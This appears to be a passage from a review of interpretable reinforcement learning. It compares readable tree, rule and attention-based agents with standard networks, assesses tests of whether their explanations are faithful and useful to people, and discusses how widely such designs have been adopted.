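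The weighting makes VIPER's trees much smaller. In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes scored a perfect 21, the same as its DQN teacher. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. VIPER also produced a three-node tree that perfectly balanced a pole on a moving cart. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, its tree was much larger, at 9,757 nodes, and scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

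VIPER needs a neural teacher, and its Pong tree also needs hand-made features. The teacher plays from the screen, but the tree receives seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle. Extracting those numbers is a large part of what DQN has to learn.

A person can follow any single path through a 769-node tree but would struggle to understand the whole policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's trees, citing Lipton's requirement that a person be able to work through the calculation. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could verify, and they succeeded. For a simplified version of Pong, their verifier found a starting position from which a 31-node tree could miss the ball, although it had played perfectly in 50 test games. They fixed the tree by adding one node and then proved that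 it never loses. This is among the best practical arguments for readable policies, although a program did the checking.

### Logical rules for stacking blocks

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does without the neural teacher. Its agent learns rules in first-order logic, which describe objects and the relations between them. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) gives a typical rule for putting one block on another: move X onto Y if both are at the top of their stacks and the goal is to have X on Y. The same rule works for any two blocks, however many blocks there are.

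The agent starts with templates that limit the form of a rule, such as how many variables it can contain. It generates the rules these templates allow and gives each one a weight. If two rules support the same move with strengths a and b, their combined strength is a + b − ab, so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. These quantities vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the weights until a few rules dominate.

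The baseline was a small fully connected network. In the unstacking task, both agents learned to take apart one column of four blocks. In windy cliff-walking, they crossed a small grid while gusts sometimes pushed them towards a cliff.

| Test | Logic agent | Network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacking, training column | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstacking, top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | 0.940 |
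| Unstacking, seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Windy cliff, training start | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff, 7 × 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The network failed at unstacking when just two blocks were swapped, but it had trained on only one starting column. As in Karel, the agents differed in their inputs as well as their architecture. The network received 343 numbers marking which block was in which position, while the logic agent received more helpful facts, such as "a is on b" and "c is on top". In windy cliff-walking, where gusts took the network to more of the grid during training, it did better than the logic agent from all three new starting positions on the original grid.

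The rules were only partly readable. For stacking, the agent invented four intermediate concepts, one of which had no meaningful interpretation, according to the paper. The rules also don't cover the case where all the blocks are on the floor, which is how the training task begins, so the agent has to move at random until it happens to start a stack.

People supplied the facts, the templates and the code that converts rule strengths into moves. Hazra and De Raedt criticise the restriction to two conditions per rule and propose a network that generates longer rules, but their agent also receives its objects and relations ready-made. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly assumes an oracle that can extract the symbolic facts at every step.

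### Trees trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent can train a decision tree directly if probabilities replace the tree's yes-or-no questions. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each node converts a weighted sum of all the inputs into a probability of going left or right. The agent follows every branch at once, in proportion to these probabilities. Such a soft tree is hard to read, so after training, the method converts it into an ordinary tree in which each node asks a yes-or-no question about only the input with the largest weight.

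Converting a soft tree or rule list into a readable one can sharply lower its score. On Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, the soft tree scored 97.9 and a standard network scored 87.7, but the readable tree scored −88. In a small StarCraft battle, a soft list of rules scored 11.3 and the network scored 6.6, but the readable list scored 0.7. Conversion did little damage on easier tasks. The readable tree balanced a pole almost perfectly, and in a simulation where drones track wildfires it scored −36, compared with the network's −87.

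These trees learned without a neural teacher, but they depended on hand-made features. The wildfire agent received six numbers, including its distance from each fire, and the StarCraft agent received 37 numbers about the units rather than the screen image. The soft tree's strong scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a tree would perform on raw images.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree with yes-or-no tests throughout training, so the tree doesn't have to be converted afterwards. The learning algorithm calculates gradients as though the tests were gradual. Each leaf contains a small formula that sets the controls, such as the steering angle, from a few of the inputs. The agent needs no teacher, but its inputs are physical measurements such as speed and position.

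By varying the number of inputs in each formula, the researchers measured directly how much readability lowered the score. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, trees with eight leaves scored 190 with one input per formula, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. A network with 68,610 weights scored 299. The trees therefore matched the network when their formulas used every input, but scored lower when the formulas were short enough to read easily.

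Paleja and colleagues also report that their trees, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, beat the baselines by up to 33% in driving tasks. The size of such a gain depends on which network the tree is compared with. In one task, which involved steadying traffic on a multi-lane ring road, a tree scored about 1,280. The largest network averaged 1,012, but a network with only 3,266 weights averaged 1,240.

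Other researchers write the whole policy as a mathematical formula, as Landajuela and colleagues did with deep symbolic policies in 2021. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) trains a standard network and, as the network learns, describes its policy using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of data. The formulas therefore depend on the network. For an agent with two continuous controls, the method fits four formulas, one for the mean and one for the variance of each control.

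### The remaining gap

The gap between readable trees and standard networks has narrowed on some tasks but not on others. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) trains trees directly with PPO and compares them with a standard network and a tree distilled from that network. The method, SYMPOL, uses yes-or-no splits throughout training and produces trees with about 50 nodes on average. A separate network estimates values during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions. The table gives each method's average score over 25 test games, and higher scores are better.

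| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Grid with a key and a door | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Grid with a larger lava field | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL roughly matches or beats the network on five of these tasks, but falls far behind on Lunar Lander and clearly behind on Pendulum. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit tasks with distinct categories, such as whether a cell contains lava, better than tasks governed by physics. Landing a spacecraft requires the agent to combine position, speed and angle, and a tree that splits on one measurement at a time needs many splits to approximate that combination. The formulas in the leaves of Paleja and colleagues' trees combine several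 measurements, which may explain those trees' much better landing scores, although they were tested on a different version of the game.

Unlike the seven tasks, Atari games don't provide meaningful inputs, so an agent with readable rules first needs something to turn the screen into objects. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* credits SCoBots, a method from 2024, as the first to produce interpretable Atari policies consistently and automatically from object-based descriptions. But SCoBots gets its rules by matching a neural network trained with PPO. Building such an agent therefore includes making an object extractor that works for each game, training the network and then extracting the rules. The rules also can't take into account any object that the extractor misses.

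Some recent work uses symbols to help a standard network learn. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a DQN agent a few incomplete rules, such as picking up a key if it is the same colour as a door. The rules push the agent towards promising actions during training, and a confidence setting allows for errors in the rules. A person can read the rules, but the network still learns the policy.

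## Tests of the explanations: whether they were true and whether they helped people

Several readable agents scored about as well as standard ones, but a good score doesn't show that an agent's explanations are accurate or that they help anyone. Early on, researchers seldom checked either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, started from 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps to explain deep reinforcement learning agents. They counted attention maps as saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

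| Source of the map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring parts of the screen | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |

All 46 claims assumed that a bright area on a map shows what the agent is focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. One of these explanations was that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for the next race. Three claims had further evidence. For one, this was maps from extra runs of the game. For the other two, researchers altered the screen and watched how the agent responded.

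Some claims could not be tested as written. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would count against this. They recommend splitting such claims into three parts: which objects are bright, what the agent has learned about them, and what it does as a result. An experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the rest of the claim holds.

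### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them move any object. Their agent had DQN's convolutional layers and learned with A2C, another common algorithm. For each altered situation, they made three post hoc maps, one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on masking objects.

Saliency maps of Breakout agents typically highlight a tunnel through the wall, but this is poor evidence that the agents have learned anything about tunnels in general. Many people believe that the agents learn to open a tunnel and aim the ball at it. If an agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should stay about equally bright on the map wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter as it moved right and dimmer as it moved left. The paddle happened to be on the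 right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the brightness still depended on where the tunnel was.

In Amidar, the player walks along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright in the maps as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to keep track of its place on a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues showed the agent false scores that were random, kept dropping to zero, never changed, or counted down from 3,000.

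The false scores lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness on the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one of the four kinds of false score. So the maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but nobody could have used them to predict which false scores would do the most harm.

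The last claim, which came from watching the maps during play, was that nearby enemies are brighter because the agent has learned to watch for them. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and brightness (within 0.07 of zero for all five enemies).

These results concern post hoc maps of one standard agent, so they don't directly count against agents with an attention bottleneck. Attention maps have an advantage over maps made by blurring, because attention weights are part of the agent's ordinary calculation. Blurring produces screens that never occur in the game, and the network's response to them may not reflect how it normally plays. But a viewer can invent a story about a bright area in either kind of map. Atrey and colleagues also warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory,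 and DeepMind's attention agent has two kinds of memory.

### What DeepMind checked

Mott and colleagues tested whether the dark areas of their attention maps mattered. In trained agents, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to one. If the brightest cell had a weight of 0.40, for example, the agent lost all information from cells with weights below 0.04. The researchers ran each of four games 15 times with this cut and 15 times without it.

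| Game | Score with the cut, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade. The results are consistent with this, but the margins of error are wide enough that the cut could also have lowered the agent's Breakout score by a fifth.

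The cut also removes less from diffuse maps than from sharply peaked ones. If a map spread its weight evenly over all 540 cells, no cell would fall below a tenth of the maximum, and the agent would lose nothing. Mott and colleagues found both kinds among the agent's four maps. Their test is therefore good evidence that a viewer can ignore the dark parts of a sharply peaked map, but weaker evidence for a diffuse one.

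In a second test, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots at fish. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish survived because it existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. This suggests that the agent was responding to what it attended to instead of replaying a memorised sequence. However, Mott and colleagues describe only one sequence and did not paste the fish into a standard agent's screen. A standard agent might have shot at the fish too, in which case the test would be evidence of good play more than of informative attention maps.

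They also found that the attention maps agreed well with saliency maps of the same agent, which were made by blurring one point at a time. In Ms. Pac-Man, blurring the area highlighted by one of the four attention maps mainly changed the agent's choice of move, while blurring the area highlighted by another mainly changed the agent's estimate of future reward. This is useful evidence that the highlighted areas affect the output, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing with them. Conclusions of that kind failed in Breakout and Amidar.

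Mott and colleagues report that their agent sets up "trip wires" in Space Invaders. It attends to a spot on either side of its ship and dodges as soon as a bullet crosses one. In mazes such as Ms. Pac-Man, they see the agent's attention move along possible future paths and describe this as planning. Both interpretations are plausible and testable. For example, an experimenter could make a bullet appear just inside or just outside the supposed trip wire and compare how often the ship dodges. Mott and colleagues present these patterns as observations from videos and acknowledge that the attention maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

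### How much one bright cell can contain

Even a perfectly accurate attention map can mislead a viewer about which parts of the screen the agent used. The agent attends to cells in a processed grid, not to pixels, and each cell already contains information from other parts of the screen.

The reach of this mixing follows from the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list. Laid over the picture, each cell of the map covers 8 × 8 pixels. The two convolutional layers give each cell access to 20 × 20 pixels. The recurrent layer then combines each cell with its immediate neighbours, which raises this to 36 × 36 pixels, about 20 times the area the viewer sees light up.

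The recurrent layer also has a memory, and at every step it mixes each cell's memory with its neighbours', so information can move one cell per step. The grid is 27 cells high and the agent makes 15 decisions a second, so information from any part of the screen can reach any other in less than two seconds. A bright cell over the Breakout paddle could contain information about a ball that was near the bricks a second ago.

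The architecture allows this, but trained agents may make little use of it. The published tests don't show whether they do. Cutting the low weights leaves the contents of the bright cells unchanged. The blurring test blurred only the last frame, after more than 200 normal ones, so it could not detect information that had arrived earlier and moved. A better test would alter the dark areas for a second or two and check whether the agent's choices change while the bright areas stay the same.

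Tang and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by selecting patches before any processing. The only information its controller receives about the current frame is the positions of the ten selected patches, so it receives no more about that frame than the highlighted patches show.

The rest of the screen still matters despite that limit, because a change in one corner can push a different patch out of the top ten. This happened when patches showing a cat displaced useful ones and the car stopped. Anyone watching the highlighted patches could see why it stopped, so the map helped to diagnose the failure, but it could not show why the agent ranked the cat so highly.

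### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had a similar argument in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace, questioned whether attention weights are reliable explanations. Jain and Wallace studied models that read a text, give each word a weight and then make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction. Vamshi and Yang still cite this challenge in their work on prototypes.

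Suppose a model rates a review as negative while attending mostly to the word "dull", and gives the same rating when someone moves all the attention to "the". It is then hard to argue that attention to "dull" explains the rating. One likely reason for such results is the kind of mixing that also affects DeepMind's agent. Most of the models Jain and Wallace tested read the whole text with a recurrent layer before applying attention, so the numbers attached to "the" could already contain information about "dull".

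Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the model alone, although a model learns its attention together with everything else. Weights that happen to give the same answer may be ones that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. The original weights helped this model more, so they evidently contained information about which words mattered.

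They also argued that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. Another account of the prediction does not refute an explanation that only has to be reasonable, but an equally good alternative is a serious problem if the explanation has to identify the unique cause. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if part of the screen changed needs the second kind of explanation.

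Neither paper tested game-playing agents, but Jain and Wallace's test would be easy to adapt to them. An experimenter could replace the attention map in DeepMind's agent with a very different one and measure how much the probability of each move changes. The chosen move alone would be misleading, because several moves are often equally good in Atari games. Mott and colleagues removed small weights but did not replace the large ones.

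### Pictures that failed to predict the agent's moves

The pictures that i-DQN's designers generated from its stored keys could be tested more directly. If they are good explanations, someone should be able to use them to predict what the agent will do.

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* reports such a test on Ms. Pac-Man. The agent had 20 keys for each action, and Annasamy and Sycara produced a picture for each key. At every step of the game, they measured how similar the current screen was to each picture and chose an action using these similarities instead of the agent's own comparisons. They then counted how often this choice matched the agent's.

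The best match rate was 31%. Random guessing among the nine possible actions would match about 11% of the time, so the pictures contained some information. But random guessing is easy to beat here, because three of the actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves. Always guessing the most common one would have been right at least a fifth of the time. When Annasamy and Sycara used small greyscale screens instead of full-sized colour ones, the best match rate fell to 20%.

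The keys still determine the agent's choices exactly, but the attempt to translate them into pictures failed. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the network that draws the pictures may be at fault, because it learned to redraw real screens and was never given a key during training. This makes little difference to a user, who can't read the keys without the pictures.

The pictures did suggest a useful hypothesis. Many of those for Ms. Pac-Man showed yellow blobs in various places, as though the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man and a move for each. Annasamy and Sycara tested this by adding one extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its usual path. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of enemy ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept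 shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

Annasamy and Sycara tested only a few hand-made cases and didn't run them on a standard DQN for comparison. Still, an explanation helped the researchers find a real weakness, even though it was a poor guide to individual moves. This fits Atrey and colleagues' view that saliency maps are good for exploring and suggesting hypotheses, provided that someone then tests those hypotheses by experiment.

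### Working out a decision tree by hand

For small trees and rule lists, faithfulness is hardly in doubt, but it remains uncertain whether people can use them.

Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to calculate a driving agent's output by hand using three models: a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. Participants saw the model and a set of inputs, such as the speeds of nearby cars, and had to work out the acceleration and the lane change. They did this three times per model, for a maximum of six correct answers on each.

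On a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001 for each). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally easy to use. It does not measure the size of the benefit, and Paleja and colleagues give significance levels and charts instead of effect sizes. The results were similar on a second driving task.

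Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected people to improve more with practice on the tree than on the network, but participants were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt. Fatigue may explain this, or the first questions may have been easier because there were fewer cars around. They also expected a picture of the traffic to make the models easier to interpret, but it did not.

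*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, which covered agents with a fixed set of actions, also included a user study comparing a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. It reported significant differences in favour of the readable models (p < 0.001).

These studies confirm that small trees are simulatable in Lipton's sense, but a person can work through a tree's calculation without understanding the policy. One of Paleja and colleagues' trees for landing a spacecraft sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal speed is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. Anyone can work out that an angle of 0.1 gives 0.41, but few people could say whether that setting will land the craft safely, or what would go wrong if the multiplier were 3. An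 engineer can check a particular case or change a threshold, which is valuable, but the study did not ask participants to find a fault or predict a crash.

### Predicting when a car will fail

Studies of prototypes addressed the more practical question of whether people could tell when to trust an agent. Kenny and colleagues reported in 2023 that their Prototype-Wrapper Network led to better-calibrated trust and better performance on the participants' task than standard explanation methods or an agent with no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent in the situations it handles well and not in those it handles badly. Vamshi and Yang credit that study with showing that prototypes chosen by people help users predict both successes and failures.

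In their own study of automatically selected prototypes, Vamshi and Yang showed 20 scenes from Car Racing to two groups of 25 people, who rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, such as a typical scene for braking. The other group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. In ten scenes from the ordinary game, the agent drove safely and the two groups gave similar ratings. In ten scenes with new types of road and red obstacles, the agent failed and the group with prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings.

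Vamshi and Yang report no statistical test of this difference, so it could partly be chance. The car also failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every familiar one, so people who had just seen pictures of ordinary roads could do well by distrusting anything that looked different, without understanding how the agent makes decisions. The sentence about millions of simulations may also have made the other group more confident. Including some unfamiliar scenes that the car handled well would have helped show whether people understood the agent or were just being cautious.

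They also asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. People rated the automatic and hand-picked prototypes about equally for acceleration and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. Ratings like these can measure only plausibility, because participants cannot know whether the bend shown in the prototype made the car brake. Vamshi and Yang nevertheless present the study as a test of both plausibility and faithfulness.

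### A test in a real car

The most realistic evidence comes from a self-driving car rather than a game. In September 2026, Kenny, Shah and colleagues at the car company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in *Nature*. It is a form of concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named human concepts. The researchers insert this layer into the middle of the car's existing planning network, so the last part of the planner has to choose a path using concepts such as "close to cyclist". According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and had it imitate the original planner's decisions.

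*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two test incidents. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist, which helped the researchers predict and fix the problem.

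In the other incident, the car stopped for a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist, but the display showed that it had not. A separate emergency system had applied the brakes, and the planner's own path would have led to a collision. After learning this, the driver was more careful around the cyclist. A driver who had only watched the car stop would have trusted it too much.

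Larger online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, but doesn't say by how much. According to Tomov, the difference in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners is less than 1%.

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concepts. This is a stronger guarantee than an attention map over mixed cells gives, but it covers only the last part of the network. In the traffic cone incident, the display correctly showed which concept made the car stop, but not why the layers below had detected a vehicle on an empty road. The explanations also do not cover systems outside the network, such as the one that stopped the car in the cyclist incident.

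### What an engineer could have known at the time

An engineer choosing an architecture needs to know whether a readable agent is better than a standard agent with a post hoc explanation, because adding the explanation doesn't require changing a working network. Most of the studies made an easier comparison. Paleja and colleagues compared their trees with a network's bare weights, and Vamshi and Yang compared showing prototypes with showing no explanation. Kenny and colleagues did compare their design with standard explanation methods and reported an advantage, but their design is a wrapper that needs a trained standard agent.

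The papers that introduced DeepMind's attention agent and i-DQN tested some of their explanations but included no experiments with users. The first PW-Net study appeared in 2023 and the tests in a real car in 2026, long after standard networks had become the default.

Better evidence was slow to arrive partly because it is hard to collect. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning By Distilling Policies Into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse, Radji and colleagues (2025) point out that studies with people are expensive and that there is no agreed measure of how interpretable a policy is, so any claim depends on the definition used. They try to evaluate interpretability without human participants. A game score takes only computing time to obtain, and everyone agrees on what it means.

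Researchers delivered the accurate, understandable account of the policy that they had promised for small trees that work with named quantities. They had not done so for agents that learn from the screen at the time when it would have influenced the choice of architecture. The attention maps passed some reasonable checks, but the pictures of memory keys mostly failed theirs, and nobody had shown that either helped a user. Even if an attention bottleneck did not reduce performance, an engineer would still have had to replace a familiar network with a less familiar one, and Mott and colleagues could not say whether the maps would make any fault easier to find.

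## Citations, code and what the field rewarded

Researchers can cite a published design, test their own work against it, extend it or run its code, but only the last two come close to adopting it. Interpretable agents did find followers, but most of those that can be traced are other specialists in interpretable reinforcement learning. Several recent methods explain standard networks instead of replacing them.

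### What citation counts can measure

Citation counts are a poor measure of adoption. They are also hard to compare fairly here, because the counts for the interpretable designs, PPO and IMPALA would all have to come from one database on the same day, and no such set is available for these papers.

PPO is a learning algorithm that works with many kinds of policy. Marton and colleagues used it to train decision trees, so their paper adds to PPO's citations even though a tree chooses the actions. The IMPALA paper introduced both a network and a way to train on many machines, and a citation may refer to either.

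Citations can also overstate the use of readable designs, since a method can be cited many times without anyone using it. *ReShap* cites VIPER and Verma and colleagues' program search in one sentence, as examples of methods that convert a trained network into something readable, but it trains its own agents with a standard convolutional network.

Enthusiasm is no better as evidence of adoption. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* appeared in September 2016, and by mid-October the computer scientist Adrian Colyer had written on his research blog that he couldn't stop thinking about its implications, but standard networks remained the default.

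### How nine later works used the designs

Some later researchers cited an interpretable design only to explain why they wanted something else. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) criticise VIPER because its trees are large and it works only with agents that estimate Q-values. In *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability*, Tjoa and Guan (2021) warn that programs assembled by automatic search, like those of Verma and colleagues, may become convoluted.

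| Later work | Earlier design | How the later work uses it |
|---|---|---|
| *ReShap* | VIPER, program search | Mentions both in passing |
| Saulières | VIPER, program search | Classifies both in a survey |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | VIPER | Criticise it in a review of earlier work |
| Tjoa and Guan | Program search | Contrast it with their own method |
| *ProtoX* | VIPER | Compares fidelity with it |
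| Pham and Cangelosi | DeepMind's attention agent | Compare their own agent with it |
| Rajabpour and colleagues | Program search | Retest its advantage over networks |
| *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* | Tang and colleagues' patch agent | Extends it and re-runs it as a baseline |
| Vamshi and Yang | Prototype-Wrapper Network | Extend it |

Four of the nine works cite the older design in a review of earlier work, three compare something with it in an experiment, and two build on it. The sample is small, and it isn't random because all nine came from searches about interpretable agents. A random sample of citing papers would probably contain more passing mentions. It might also contain papers that used a readable design for other reasons, which these searches could not have found.

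A wider survey of the same niche, by Saulières, covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, chosen without regard to citation counts. He lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that learn a readable surrogate for an opaque one (the surrogate subgroups in his table add up to 35). Researchers therefore did not give up on direct designs in favour of surrogates.

The 54 works are spread over six kinds of policy, though, so an engineer who wanted a readable replacement for DQN's network would have found dozens of proposals and no obvious favourite. The largest group is the 20 works on hierarchical policies, which split a task into sub-tasks, and only 12 of those focus on interpretability. Of the rest, 12 use rules, ten use trees, five use graphs, four use equations and three use programs. DeepMind's attention agent, the patch agent and i-DQN are not in the table, and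 VIPER and the program search are in its surrogate half because both imitate a trained network.

The specialists were also slow to organise. In 2024, eight years after the first symbolic agent, *Towards A Research Community In Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* proposed what it describes as the first venue on the subject, a workshop called InterpPol. The open questions it lists include what advantages readable policies have over neural networks, and whether anyone should develop them in fields where transparency is not essential. With these questions still unanswered, outsiders do not yet have a strong reason to switch.

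### From patches to proto-objects

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* is the clearest case of one design building on another. It appeared five years after Tang and colleagues' patch agent, and its agent also ranks parts of the screen and passes only the positions of the top-ranked parts to a small controller, but it ranks proto-objects instead of patches.

Square patches are an awkward unit because one patch may cover both road and grass. The newer agent reduces the picture to at most eight colours and treats each connected area of one colour as a proto-object. It describes each one with 11 numbers for properties such as colour, centre, area and width. An attention layer then ranks these descriptions, and the agent keeps only the top one. The controller receives two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of that region's centre, while the patch agent's controller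 received twenty.

This works because the attention layer and the controller evolve together. If attention always picks the same kind of region, such as the road, the controller doesn't need an input describing what the region contains. A viewer can then see the single region that guides the car. The agent has 1,406 weights, compared with 3,667 for the patch agent. The attention layer shrinks from 1,184 weights to 63, and the controller's LSTM shrinks from 2,432 to 1,280 because it has fewer inputs.

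For a fair comparison, the researchers retrained the patch agent under the same conditions as their own proto-object agent. Because they had only one desktop computer, they halved the population, the number of generations and the number of games per candidate, which cut the total number of games to an eighth. With this reduced training, the proto-object agent matched or exceeded the patch agent's scores and trained 2.6 times faster.

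This is progress on a readable design, and it involves no trained standard agent. But the new agent was tested only on CarRacing and DoomTakeCover, the same two games Tang and colleagues used in 2020. Its picture processing suits games with flat areas of colour, and it has not been tested on the harder scenes that Tang and colleagues expected to require more than positions. A design can improve in this way for years without becoming a more plausible general replacement.

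### Explaining standard agents in 2026

Two methods from 2026 instead leave the standard network in place. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that they aim to explain opaque policies, whereas other researchers try to learn readable ones.

Their method, ORCAID, turns a trained agent with continuous controls into a short list of rules:

1. It runs the agent and records the situations it reaches. Agents spend much of their time in a few kinds of situation, so ORCAID groups similar ones and draws samples evenly from the groups, with a little random noise added. It then asks the agent what it would do in each sample.
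2. It builds a decision tree whose questions can combine several measurements, such as whether speed plus twice the height is below some limit. VIPER's trees test only one measurement at a time.
3. In each leaf of the tree, it fits a simple formula for every control and drops measurements that hardly affect the result.
4. It merges neighbouring leaves that behave alike, and the remaining leaves become rules.

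ORCAID repeats these steps, adding situations that its own rules lead to, much as program search does. On nine control tasks, its rules imitated the agents more accurately than earlier methods, with fewer parameters. The researchers also used the rules to improve the original networks, so engineers have a practical reason to extract rules even if they never use them for control.

A parameter count doesn't measure how hard combined questions are to understand. A person can picture "the car is left of centre" more easily than a weighted sum of position, speed and angle. ORCAID has fewer rules to read, but each may take more work.

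*ReShap* tries the same with agents that take screen images as input. It trains them using Stable-Baselines3 and its standard convolutional network, which here condenses four stacked images into 16 numbers. It records 1,000 episodes of play, then fits a decision tree or a simple equation to predict the agent's action from those numbers.

It also calculates how much each number contributes to a decision, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result. Suppose an output is 0 without either of two features, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 10 with both. Adding the first feature raises the output by 4 when the second is absent and by 8 when the second is present, so the first feature's Shapley value is the average, 6. The second feature's value is 4, and the two values add up to the full 10.

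The 16 numbers are hard to interpret because they come from the convolutional network, and training gave none of them a meaning. A branch of the tree might test whether feature 7 is above 0.3, which a person can check without knowing what feature 7 represents. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the policies in ordinary English. This makes them easier to read, but a plausible description of feature 7 could still misstate what it represents.

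*ReShap* also shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity without being informative. On Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with A2C took the same action throughout the recorded play. A surrogate that always chose that action would have had perfect fidelity but would have shown only that training had failed.

Regulation may not shift this work towards new architectures. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires instructions that describe a high-risk system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That wording does not require a readable architecture, so a company could try to comply by adding an explanation to an existing network.

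### The network that comes with the software

In a typical explanation project, researchers download a library, train an agent and then explain it. They make choices about interpretability only in the last step, after the network is fixed. *ReShap* followed this path. The published code for *ProtoX* skips the training step, and users following its instructions download trained agents instead, some of them from the group that maintains Stable-Baselines3.

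Other libraries lead to similar networks. CleanRL, which puts each algorithm in a single file for people to read and copy, hard-codes the 2015 DQN convolutions in its main PPO script for Atari. RLlib has an attention option, but it attends to earlier moments in the game rather than regions of the screen, so it doesn't produce the kind of map Mott and colleagues wanted.

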